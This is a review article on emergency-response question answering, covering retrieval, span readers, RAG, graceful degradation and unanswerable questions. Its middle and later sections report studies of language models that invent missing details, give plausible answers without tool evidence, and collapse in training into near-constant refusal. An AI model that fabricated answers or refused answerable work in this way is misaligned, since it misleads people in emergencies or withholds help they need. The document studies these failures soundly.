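# Question-answering systems in emergency response: behaviour when documents are incomplete, questions are ambiguous or hardware is limited

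## How a system finds answers in disaster documents

A question-answering system for emergency response takes a question in everyday language, such as "Is the shelter open?", and searches bulletins, manuals, situation reports or public posts for the answer. Its users may be residents, call-takers or staff in an emergency operations centre, and many of their questions are short and practical. In *Multi Stage Retrieval for Web Search During Crisis*, Tcaciuc, Rege Cambrin and Garza (2025) used queries that originate in incident forms of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. One query is "What roads are closed?", and a document that answers it begins "Hwy 76 is closed both directions".

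Question-answering systems for disasters predate current language models. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, people posted much useful information on Twitter but had no good way to search it, according to New Breeze (2015). A national research institute responded with DISAANA, a public tool for searching and analysing disaster posts.

Most current systems work in two steps. They first search for a few passages (short sections of a document) that seem relevant to the question, and a second model then produces the answer from those passages. In extractive question answering, this model copies a stretch of text, known as a span, word for word. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model writes a new answer from the passages. Most experiments on either method use Wikipedia articles or trivia questions, and only a few use disaster material.

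### Searching

BM25, a widely used keyword search method, scores each document by the words it shares with the question. A rare word such as "levee" raises the score more than a common one, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. The score is also adjusted for length so that long documents don't rank higher just because they contain more words. BM25 is fast, but it misses paraphrases. For example, the post "Hwy 76 is shut" shares no words with the question "What roads are closed?". Dense search addresses this by using a neural network to turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together. The system then retrieves the passages closest to the question. Many systems combine keyword and dense search, then add a reranker, a slower model that compares each shortlisted passage with the question and reorders the list.

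Tcaciuc and colleagues used all of these methods in sequence on posts and news from ten disaster events. BM25 keyword search kept 200 documents for each query, a reranker cut them to 60, and dense search with a second reranking narrowed the pool again. The full sequence took about 1,024 seconds per event, compared with 1,092 for dense search alone and 914 for keyword search alone, and the resulting daily summaries differed little in quality. More broadly, they point out that later stages cannot recover a document that the search step has dropped.

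Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, measured how much accuracy depends on finding the right text. Their system, DrQA, was an early neural version of the two-stage design. It gave exactly the expected answer to 69.5% of general-knowledge questions when given the right paragraph, 49.4% when given the right article, and 27.1% when it had to search the whole of Wikipedia. Yet for 77.8% of the questions, the answer's text appeared somewhere in the five articles that the search step returned. Much of the loss therefore came after the search, and Chen and colleagues traced many errors to sentences that were on the topic but didn't answer the question. They also note that people wrote the questions while looking at a particular paragraph, so the wording can be vague without it. This makes the test harder than ordinary encyclopedia use, but perhaps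 not harder than an emergency, where someone may ask "Is the shelter open?" without saying which shelter. Newer models do better than DrQA, but they still need the right passage.

*DisastIR* (Yin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 open-source search models on 9,600 queries that a language model had generated from disaster documents. No model was best at every type of search. NV-Embed-v2 scored 74.8 on question-answering searches but only 43.2 on searches of Twitter posts, where SFR-Embedding-Mistral scored 70.4. There were also large gaps between results on general benchmarks and results on *DisastIR*, so an agency that picks its search model from a general ranking may choose one that works poorly on disaster documents.

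### Marking a span

The usual way to select a span is the one that Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the language model of that name. BERT processes the question and the passage as one sequence and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Call the vector of the i-th token T_i. Training for question answering adds two more vectors, S for starts and E for ends. The product S·T_i scores token i as the first token of the answer, E·T_j scores token j as the last, and the span's score is their sum:

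score(i, j) = S·T_i + E·T_j, where j does not come before i.

The system returns the span with the highest total score. A passage of 197 tokens, the average length in DisastIR, contains 19,503 possible spans, and some systems limit span length to reduce this number. DrQA allowed at most 16 tokens, which is enough for a name or a date but short for an evacuation instruction.

Suppose a resident asks "When does the shelter open?" and the search step supplies a bulletin that reads "Mill Street bridge closes at 21:00". The span reader still scores every pair. "21:00" might get 2.0 as a start and 1.7 as an end, 3.7 in all, while "Mill Street bridge" gets 0.4. The highest total wins however low it is, and the resident sees "21:00". Converting the scores to probabilities does not help. The standard conversion, the softmax, is

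P_start(i) = exp(S·T_i) / Σ_k exp(S·T_k),

with the sum running over all tokens k. The probabilities add up to one whether or not the passage holds an answer.

Clark and Gardner (2017) point out in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* that ordinary training doesn't put the scores from different passages on the same scale, because adding the same constant to every score in a passage leaves the probabilities unchanged. They also found that a model trained only on passages with answers puts high confidence in any phrase of the right type. Asked how many tree species are in the rainforest, their model scored the correct "1,100" in one passage lower than "1,160,000" in another, which was an area in square miles. Their most direct remedy was to train on several paragraphs at once, some without the answer, and compute the probabilities over all of them together. A span reader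 always returns text unless it has something like the explicit "no answer" option that Devlin and colleagues added, which competes with the spans.

### Copying and writing

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) traces RAG to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues, who added retrieved passages to the input of the model that writes the answer. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) describes a RAG system for relief work. The system rewords each question several times, searches a database of paragraphs with each wording and merges the rankings. A language model then writes the answer, and a final step checks each claim against the retrieved documents and corrects the citations.

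That last step is there because a written answer can depart from its sources. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) note in *ACL-Verbatim* that language models tend to override retrieved text with what they learned in training. A model trained on hundreds of shelter notices could supply the usual opening hours when the local bulletin gives none.

Recski and colleagues use a system that searches as RAG does but returns only verbatim spans. They tested the extraction step on 100 pairs of a query and a section of a research paper. A small model with 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored 53.6 out of 100 on word overlap with the spans that human annotators had marked. The best of the large language models tested, which included GLM-5 and Qwen 3.6 35B, scored 48.7. The small model depended partly on a large one, because Qwen had labelled its training data, and the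 test covered only 20 queries, all about computational linguistics. Still, the result gives little reason to think that copying needs a very large model. Copying prevents the system from inventing sentences, but the score of 53.6 shows that it can still easily copy the wrong ones.

An extractive system cannot compose an answer. If a user asks "Is the shelter open?", it can return "opens at 18:00 on Tuesday", but the user must check whether that time has passed. A RAG system can answer "yes", combine two bulletins or simplify official language, but each of these can introduce an error that is not in any document.

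### A Japanese disaster system

Yasuno (2026), in *Disaster Question Answering with LoRA Efficiency and Accurate End Position*, applied the extractive method to disaster documents. The data are 1,000 Japanese question-answer pairs from official response documents, emergency procedures and reports of past disasters, covering earthquakes, floods, typhoons and volcanic activity. The model received the passage with each question, so the scores measure only the second stage, not the search step.

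The system starts from a Japanese version of BERT and adds a Bi-LSTM, an older kind of network that processes the text once forwards and once backwards. Yasuno reasons that emergency procedures are sequences of steps and that the extra pass helps the system follow them. Separate layers then score possible start and end points for the answer. To save computation in training, Yasuno used LoRA, which freezes the original model and learns a small correction to some of its matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, here of rank 4. Training adjusted 6.7 million of 117 million parameters (5.7%), but the LoRA corrections can account for little of that. Correcting two 768-by-768 matrices in each of BERT's 12 layers takes only 147,456 parameters at rank 4, so most of the 6.7 million must belong to the added layers. Answering a question still requires running the whole model.

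| Measure | What it counts | Full system | BERT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-position accuracy | Answers with the correct last token | 70.4% | 45.3% |
| Start-position accuracy | Answers with the correct first token | 65.3% | not given |
| Exact match | Answers with the whole span correct | 0.672 | 0.423 |
| Span F1 | Overlap in tokens with the correct span | 0.885 | 0.678 |

Exact match and F1 come from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a collection of more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs that became the standard test for span readers. Exact match is the share of answers whose text equals a reference answer after the scorer removes punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit and is calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the returned words that belong to the reference answer, and recall is the share of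 the reference answer's words that the system returned. Word order does not affect F1.

An invented bulletin reads, "Residents of the river district should take Route 9 north unless the road is flooded." If the question is which way to drive, the correct span is "Route 9 north unless the road is flooded", which is seven words without the article. A system that stops too early returns "Route 9 north". Its exact match is 0, precision is 3/3, recall is 3/7, and F1 is 0.60. A second system starts one word too soon and returns "take Route 9 north unless the road is flooded". This answer is good, and its F1 is 0.93, but its exact match is also 0. Exact match therefore gives a harmless error and a dangerous one the same score. F1 separates them here, but only by counting words, so the dangerous error would score higher in a longer instruction. If the bulletin had read "Route 9 north past the fire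 station to the Hillside school unless the road is flooded", an answer that left out the condition would have an F1 of 0.82.

Rajpurkar and colleagues found that people also make errors by these measures, scoring 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, mostly because they differ over whether to include optional phrases, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Extra words that hardly matter in an encyclopedia question may state the condition on which an evacuation order depends. This is a good reason for Yasuno's attention to the end position, and it may be even stronger in Japanese, where the verb and any negation of it come at the end of the clause.

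By contrast, exact match and F1 tend to underrate written answers. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human verdicts on 1,288 answers that eight language models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, gave to general questions. The correlation with the human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the verdicts of another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B. Exact match gives no credit, for example, for "93.5%" where the reference answer is "93.5". A comparison of a RAG system with a span reader on exact match and F1 will therefore tend to favour the span reader.

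### Checking the figures

Yasuno's figures are inconsistent. The paper counts an answer as an exact match only if its start and end positions are both correct, so exact match cannot exceed the lower of the two position accuracies, 65.3%. The paper reports 67.2%. The scoring program may have compared text and ignored position, as the usual SQuAD scorer does according to the documentation of PrimeQA, a question-answering toolkit. A phrase that occurs twice in a passage would then count as correct wherever the system marked it. That would explain the excess, but it is a guess, and it contradicts the paper's formula.

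Yasuno also multiplies every end-position probability by 3 to stress accurate endings. The results add up to three instead of one, and a single value can exceed one (0.6 becomes 1.8), so they can't be read as probabilities. The multiplication doesn't change which end position ranks first, because every value grows by the same factor. It would affect the choice of span only if the system added start and end values together, and the paper does not specify how it combines them.

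A larger doubt is that the scores may partly reflect questions used in training, because some versions trained on 1,000 samples, the dataset holds 1,000 pairs, and the paper describes no separate test set. Devlin and colleagues got the same F1 of 0.885 on SQuAD with the smaller of their two BERT models, but they used nearly 90 times as many training questions. The match is surprising, although scores in Japanese and English are not strictly comparable. Yasuno also writes that more training data brought minimal improvement, but the reported end-position accuracy of plain BERT rises from 9.5% with 500 samples to 45.3% with 1,000.

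If the averages are roughly right, the 33% or so of answers that are not exact must have an average F1 of about 0.65 for the overall F1 to reach 0.885. A typical error would then score close to the 0.60 of the evacuation route without its condition. Yasuno reports that most failures are boundary errors in answers with several clauses, or cases with more than one valid interpretation. Emergency instructions often have several clauses, so the data do not fully support the claim that the accuracy suits real disaster response. Yasuno leaves field tests to future work.

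The preprocessing kept only questions that a span of the supplied text could answer. The system was therefore never given a passage that lacked the answer, and no experiment supports Yasuno's statement that the system degrades gracefully when documents are incomplete.

Officials write emergency documents in haste, while the facts are still changing, and replace them within hours. As Yasuno notes, disasters are rare and strike limited areas, so there are few examples to train on and much of the content is local, such as the names of shelters and closed bridges. The vocabulary changes with the type of disaster, and length varies too. The passages that Yin and colleagues gathered range from a six-token fragment to protocols of more than 2,500 tokens. Tcaciuc and colleagues used a collection of 468,178 texts from seven days around the 2020 Beirut explosion, and they describe social media in a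 crisis as redundant and often contradictory. Outdated documents also remain in a collection. If officials close a shelter at three, the noon bulletin that listed it as open is still there, and it matches a question about the shelter just as well as the bulletin that replaced it.

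## What graceful degradation means for a system that answers questions

Graceful degradation is a planned, visible and limited loss of service as conditions worsen, rather than a sudden or hidden failure. A car engine's limp-home mode, for example, lets the driver finish a trip at reduced speed after a fault. The idea comes from fault-tolerant computing, the study of systems that keep working when some of their parts fail. The engineering definition needs some adaptation for question-answering systems, which can also go wrong when all the hardware works, because the documents are poor or the question is unclear.

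### Origins in fault-tolerant computing

The term "graceful degradation" was in use by 1985, when it appeared in the subtitle of Mahaney and Schneider's *Inexact Agreement*. *Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) presents a way to specify what a degraded program may do. The designer lists the constraints that hold in good conditions, such as "no site has crashed", and writes a specification for each set of constraints. The program follows its preferred specification while all the constraints hold. When the environment breaks one, a looser specification permits behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated". For example, a queue normally hands out its oldest item, but if another user has locked that item, a degraded queue may hand out the oldest unlocked one. The specifications form a lattice rather than a single ranking, because two that drop different constraints may not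 be comparable.

"Graceful degradation" means little without a specification. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues point out in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions* (2007) that any system could claim to degrade gracefully just by not shutting down. They designed storage systems that keep old versions of every file. If the newest version becomes unavailable, the system returns an earlier state and measures how much was lost. If that state reflects only k of the n commands issued, its degradation degree is n − k. The files in it must also be consistent with one another. One command may change two files, so taking the newest surviving copy of each can produce a combination that never existed.

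The same can happen with emergency documents. Suppose officials move a shelter and change the evacuation route in one update, and the system finds the new shelter but the old route. Both come from official documents, but no official recommended combining them. The degree n − k is harder to apply here, because a phone without a network can show only the time of the last bulletin it received, not how many it has missed since.

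The user also has to know that the service is weaker. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues describe degraded modes that a specification may define in advance, such as slow, limited or emergency service. They distinguish signalled failures, which the system detects and reports with a warning, from unsignalled ones. The detector can also fail, by missing a loss of service or raising a false alarm. In question answering, the user gets a wrong answer without warning when the detector misses a failure, and the system withholds a correct answer when the detector raises a false alarm.

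*Benign Failure Models for Shared Memory* also limits the kind of failure allowed. When more components fail than a gracefully degrading construction can tolerate, the construction may fail too, but only in the ways its components do. If the components can only crash, it cannot return false values. By this standard, a system that answers from bulletins might repeat an error in a bulletin but would not add errors of its own.

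### How it differs from related terms

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. Both are about avoiding failure, while graceful degradation is about the service a system still provides when it has not fully avoided failure.

The terms that begin with "fail" are less settled. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that car engineers used them inconsistently and proposed exact definitions. For a combination of faults f, they set o(f) = 1 if the system does its job in a safe state, 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. A safe state is one that poses no unreasonable risk. They also compare the available performance, p_a(f), with the nominal performance, p_nom, expected without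 faults.

| Term | Definition | Example in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | o(f) = 1 and p_a(f) ≥ p_nom | A second server takes over and users get the same answers |
| Fail-degraded | o(f) = 1 and p_a(f) < p_nom | The language model stops working and the system quotes passages |
| Fail-safe | o(f) = 0 | The system stops answering and shows an emergency number |
| Fail-unsafe | o(f) = −1 | The system sends a driver down a flooded road |

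Graceful degradation covers fail-degraded behaviour and, as a last step, fail-safe behaviour. Each label holds only for a stated combination of faults, and Stolte and colleagues note that one uncovered combination invalidates a claim about the whole system. Whether a state is safe also depends on the circumstances. When one of two steering motors switches off, the car remains safe only if the other can steer it well enough. Similarly, refusing to answer is safe only if the user can get the information elsewhere, which may not be possible in a flood if the phone lines are down.

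### The definition applied to answering

A question-answering system degrades gracefully if it has a suitable weaker service to fall back on for each way the documents, the question or the hardware can get worse. The designers must specify each weaker service in advance and state how dangerous it can be. The service must stay within that limit, and users must be able to see that it is weaker. For instance, if the documents lack part of the answer, the system might give the rest and say what is missing. If the network fails, it might search the bulletins stored on the phone and show the time of the newest one.

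Some applications don't need to tell users when they have fallen back to a simpler response. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a phone word game that gives generic hints when its language model fails, and says the player may not notice. This works well in a game, where a generic hint does no harm. But a resident who gets a stock reply about evacuation routes needs to know that it does not come from today's bulletins.

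Language models do not reliably degrade in this way on their own. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke the software tools that AI agents were using. The agents ran on two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, and their tasks were unrelated to disasters. The faults lowered the average task completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The study classed 56% of the 450 runs with faults as partial degradation, which typically meant that the agent finished the task but with much lower quality. It counted graceful degradation separately. About 71% of the faults were explicit error messages, so the agents often had a clear sign that something was wrong.

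In 27 of the runs, the agent gave a plausible answer without evidence from its tools. One agent did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. The same behaviour appeared in 21 of the matching runs without faults, so faults were not the main cause. An agency that tests only in good conditions could miss this behaviour because the answers look fine.

### A ladder of outputs

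A designer can arrange the possible outputs as a ladder, roughly from the most useful to the least:

1. A full answer, with its source and time.
2. A partial answer that names the gap.
3. A quotation of the relevant passage with its time, which leaves the conclusion to the user.
4. A question back to the user.
5. A referral to a person or office, with the last official instruction.
6. A plain refusal.

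Some working systems have parts of such a ladder. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents on small language models, can return a partial answer that notes which subtasks failed. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes a ladder for hardware in a system that runs a solar telescope. The system normally calls a language model over the network. After three failed calls in a row, each with a five-second limit, it switches within a minute to plain data summaries, and the design provides for a local model to take over the decisions. The next steps down are fixed rules and then manual observation. The system logs the time of every switch, and separate safety layers check each command before it runs. The designers have not yet benchmarked the local model, so that step is still largely a plan.

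Zhou and colleagues cite two measures from Fox and Brewer that help compare levels of degradation. Harvest is the fraction of the data that a response reflects, and yield is the probability of completing a request. A partial answer lowers harvest but maintains yield, whereas a refusal lowers both.

A single ladder is still a simplification because some outputs can't be ranked against each other, which is also why Herlihy and Wing needed a lattice. The system should quote an old bulletin with its time and respond to an unclear question by asking for clarification, but neither output is a weaker form of the other. Suppose four conditions can each hold or fail: the documents contain the answer, they are current, the question has one meaning, and the language model is running. The designers then have to choose an output for each of the 16 combinations.

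### A flood bulletin and four questions

The following bulletin is invented. Assume that it is the newest document the system holds.

> Flood bulletin, 14:10. Mill Road bridge is closed. Residents of Zone B should leave by Station Road. The school is open as a shelter.

At 14:20 a driver asks, "Is the bridge open?" The system should answer in full: "No. Mill Road bridge is closed, according to the 14:10 bulletin." The bulletin is ten minutes old, answers the question directly and mentions only one bridge. Because the reply names the bridge, a driver who meant a different one can notice the mistake. An error would also do fairly little harm here, since a driver who avoids a bridge that has just reopened mostly loses time.

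At 17:00 a resident of Zone B asks, "Is Station Road still open?" The best output quotes the latest bulletin on the device: "Bulletin of 14:10: 'Residents of Zone B should leave by Station Road.' This device has no newer bulletin." The resident gets the instruction and can see how old it is. A "no" would have no support in the text, and a "yes" would go beyond it, because the bulletin recommends the road without stating that it is open and is almost three hours old.

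"Can I bring my dog?" needs a partial answer: "The school is open as a shelter. The 14:10 bulletin does not mention pets." The user has not named a destination, but asking for one would waste time because the bulletin does not mention pets for any location. A refusal would leave out the useful fact that the school is open. If a RAG system answered with the usual rule for shelters and that rule was wrong for this school, staff might turn the family away at the door, or the family might stay at home because of the dog.

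The answer to "Should we leave?" depends on where the user is, so the system should ask, and include the instruction in the same message: "Are you in Zone B? At 14:10, officials told Zone B to leave by Station Road." A user whose connection drops before they can reply will then still have the instruction. If the user is not in Zone B, the system should give the emergency line's number and explain that the last instruction covers only Zone B, which does not mean that people in other zones have been advised to stay.

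A plain refusal would suit a question about drinking water if the system had no document on the subject and no contact to offer, but it does not suit any of the four questions.

### Three hard cases

A system that always refuses does not degrade gracefully, even though its designers can specify the refusal in advance, every user can see it, and the system never gives a wrong route. Degradation is a loss of service as conditions worsen, and this system refuses even when it has a complete bulletin from ten minutes ago.

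This case can arise by accident in training. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, rewarded a model with 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value c in between for a safe fallback, such as "I don't know". A model that always tries earns its success rate on average, and one that always falls back earns c. When the success rate is below c, giving up therefore pays better than trying everything. In a maze task, one standard training method collapsed into constant fallback at every tested c of 0.3 or more. Once the model almost always falls back, the training signal that could correct it nearly vanishes. Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with

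(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E),

where p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of error. As p_S approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so constant fallback becomes the wrong strategy for any c below 1.

On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting of a model based on Qwen3-4B-Base reduced errors to 8.9%, from 79.1% with a setting that gave no credit for fallback. Successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so the cautious setting must have declined at least 73% of the problems. A system that refuses often can therefore still be useful, depending on how many of the declined questions it would have answered correctly and what the user loses with each refusal.

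Another system might slow down under load but still answer correctly. Avižienis and colleagues list slow service as a degraded mode, but they also count late delivery as a type of failure. The slowdown is graceful only if the answer arrives within a time limit, because a correct evacuation route is useless once the road has flooded. The specification should therefore state how long the user may have to wait and what the system shows after that, for example the quoted passage instead of a written answer. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, the larger model failed to finish 20 runs with faults, and 18 of these ended only when they reached the 50-minute limit.

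Degradation is most deceptive when a system's accuracy falls smoothly but its tone stays the same. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* replaced 10% and then 30% of the passages a RAG system had retrieved with random ones. Mean F1 fell from 0.548 to 0.442, which the paper describes as gradual rather than abrupt. But only the tester sees this average over many questions. Each user gets one answer, and if the system writes "Yes, Station Road is open" with the same confidence at both noise levels, nothing warns the user that the answer has become less reliable. A sudden breakdown with an error message would be safer, because the user would know to look elsewhere.

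### Yasuno's claim

Yasuno claims graceful degradation in two sentences of the supplementary material, writing that error handling covers network interruptions, incomplete documents and ambiguous queries, and that the algorithms have "graceful degradation strategies" which put critical information first under poor conditions. The paper does not describe what the system returns in any of these cases, what warning the user sees or how much worse the answers may get. It therefore meets none of the conditions in the definition, although the code may do more than the paper describes.

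Putting critical information first is a recognised strategy. Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, describe systems that shed non-critical features and preserve critical ones. This strategy requires a list of what is critical, and Yasuno gives none. Other parts of Yasuno's paper also weaken the claim. The discussion lists highly ambiguous questions among the remaining challenges, and the abstract says a lightweight version for disasters with limited power and communication is future work.

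The published formulas include no option for "no answer", so a reader that follows them would have to answer the question about the dog with some span of the flood bulletin, perhaps "The school". The reported scores do not cover such questions.

A test of graceful degradation would keep the question fixed and change the conditions. *GRACE* (2026) does this for GraphRAG, a form of RAG that stores its evidence as a network of linked facts. It tests each question with five states of the evidence: complete support, missing support, two kinds of distraction, and a conflict with what the model learned in training. One way of organising the evidence by relevance improved accuracy wherever the evidence still supported an answer, but reduced it when a critical link was missing. A change that improves accuracy under ordinary conditions can therefore make degradation worse.

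A test of Yasuno's system could use the full flood bulletin, then remove the sentence about the school, then add a distracting notice about a bridge in another town. It would also have to include ambiguous questions, cut the network before and during a search, and combine these faults, since each of the three claims might hold when tested alone but fail when tested with another. For every run, the testers would record the exact output, any warning, the time taken, whether the supplied text supported the answer, and whether the output matched the specification for that condition, which Yasuno would have to write first.

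## Documents that do not contain the answer

A collection of documents may not cover the subject of a question, may cover the subject but omit the requested fact, or may contain only part of the answer. Suppose a flood bulletin announces that a school is open as a shelter and gives its closing time, but no document mentions water, dogs or food. If a resident asks whether the tap water is safe, the whole subject is missing. If they ask whether the shelter takes dogs, the documents cover the shelter but lack that fact. If they ask when the shelter closes and whether it serves food, the documents answer only the first part.

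When the documents don't cover a subject at all, the gap is usually easiest to detect. Even the best passage matches the question poorly, so the system can refuse to answer whenever the top search score is below a limit. One system built for the Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, does this. A missing fact about a subject the documents do cover is the hardest gap to detect, because a search score measures only how closely a passage resembles the question. The bulletin about the school doesn't mention dogs, but it matches "Does the shelter take dogs?" nearly as well as it would if it did.

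Related passages also tend to contain something that looks like an answer. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system on documents from fields such as finance, law and medicine, and sorted its errors into 16 types. When they asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium was traded on, the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange". The documents did not give the exchange, but some highly ranked irrelevant passages mentioned New York.

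When only part of the answer is available, a system can point out the gap and still get the answer wrong. Leung and colleagues asked a system which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, had received the longer prison sentence. Price had received eight years and Torres four, but the system replied that Torres's sentence was longer and added that the context did not mention Price's.

In that example, the collection contained Price's sentence. The search step found the right passage, but the reranker placed it too low to reach the model that wrote the answer. This model receives only a few passages, which do not show whether the information is missing from the collection or the search failed. It could accurately have answered "The passages found do not give Price's sentence", but not "There is no record of Price's sentence".

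The experiments below used encyclopedia articles, research papers, invented companies and a video game rather than emergency documents, so their error rates are only a rough guide to what an agency would see.

### The "no answer" score

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, created a standard test using questions whose answers are missing from the text. They paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that a given Wikipedia paragraph could not answer, and added them to SQuAD to make SQuAD 2.0. Each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whales, but doesn't name the treaty. For the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

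The best system Rajpurkar and colleagues tested on SQuAD 2.0 scored an F1 of 66.3, against 89.5 for people. A system that declined every question would have scored 48.9. The same design had reached 85.8 on the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer. When systems or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible but incorrect answer in the passage. The researchers also made easier sets of unanswerable questions by pairing questions with other paragraphs from the same article, or by swapping names and numbers in the question. The best scores on those sets were at least 15.4 points higher, which supports the view that systems have more difficulty when a passage is closely related to the question but lacks the answer.

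The "no answer" option that Devlin and colleagues added to BERT relies on a special marker that begins every input. Call its vector C. During training, they treated each unanswerable question as if its answer started and ended at this marker. The score for "no answer" is then

s_null = S·C + E·C,

with the same S and E as for ordinary spans. The system returns its best span only if

S·T_i + E·T_j > s_null + τ.

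The margin τ is a number that the designers tune on a separate set of questions.

Suppose the question is again "When does the shelter open?" and τ is 1.0. The scores below are invented, except that "21:00" keeps its earlier total of 3.7.

| Passage | Best span | Span score | "No answer" score | Lead | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mill Street bridge closes at 21:00" | "21:00" | 3.7 | 2.9 | 0.8 | No answer |
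| "The shelter closes at 22:00" | "22:00" | 5.6 | 3.9 | 1.7 | "22:00" (wrong) |
| "The shelter opens at 18:00" | "18:00" | 7.9 | 1.2 | 6.7 | "18:00" (correct) |

The margin blocks the wrong answer about the bridge but lets through the wrong closing time for the shelter. A τ of 2.0 would block both and keep the correct answer, while a τ of 7.0 would block all three.

BERT answers a question only when its best answer scores higher than the "no answer" option by more than a set margin, τ. With this rule, it reached an F1 of 83.1 on SQuAD 2.0. Devlin and colleagues chose the τ that gave the highest F1 on the tuning set, where half of the questions were unanswerable. An agency whose users ask a different mix would need a different margin. F1 also penalises refusing an answerable question as heavily as giving a wrong answer, such as a wrong evacuation route.

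The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 may be easier to detect than those people ask in real use. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites an analysis by Yatskar, who found them generally easy to detect. Many mix up names or assume something false. Residents in a flood ask what they need to know without having seen the bulletin, rather than trying to write trick questions.

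### Sufficient context

A RAG system's answer can come from the passages it retrieves or from the model's training. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to separate the two sources. Passages are sufficient for a question if the information in them supports a plausible answer, and insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. A system can apply this definition while it is running because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. For the same reason, sufficient passages can be false.

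In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of someone asking which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error code is supposedly named after. A passage that explains what a 404 error is and why it occurs is highly relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't name the laboratory.

Joren and colleagues tested whether a program could make this judgement by having people label 115 questions paired with passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93.0% of the time. A check for whether the known correct answer appeared in the text agreed 80.9% of the time, but a live system could not run that check because it does not have the correct answer.

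They then gave the same questions to five models from 2024. The passages were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Declined, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
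| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 2 wrong answers in 63 with good passages and 19 in 52 with poor ones, so its excellent record with good passages did not predict how it would behave with poor ones. With so few questions, smaller differences between the models mean little.

A model may give more wrong answers with insufficient passages than with none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Part of the increase may be because questions with insufficient passages are harder in general, but its size suggests that related text makes the model more likely to answer.

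Joren and colleagues advise against refusing every question whose passages are insufficient, because the models in their larger tests still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers came from facts learned in training, and others were guesses, which are right half the time on a yes-or-no question. The researchers instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer is correct. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, predicts the risk of error from the two, and the system declines to answer when the risk is too high. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10% compared with using the model's estimate alone. There was no gain for Gemma on Musique, a set of questions that require several linked facts.

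The argument against strict refusal is weaker for emergency questions. A model may have memorised an actor's birthplace, but its training data cannot include whether a shelter opened this afternoon. If the bulletins don't include this information, even a correct "yes" is a guess, and the user can't tell whether it is right.

### Reasoning models and newer tests

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before they answer often fail to notice missing information. They tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The questions cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated knowledge, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. In one example, a dog owner with a prescription of 5 mg per kg asks how much to give but does not state the dog's weight. The main measure was how often a model abstained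 on questions that called for abstention.

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which developers had made them, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Giving s1.1 a longer reasoning budget improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often invented the missing detail, and sometimes gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Model size made almost no difference to abstention among the Llama models, but an instruction describing when to abstain improved it.

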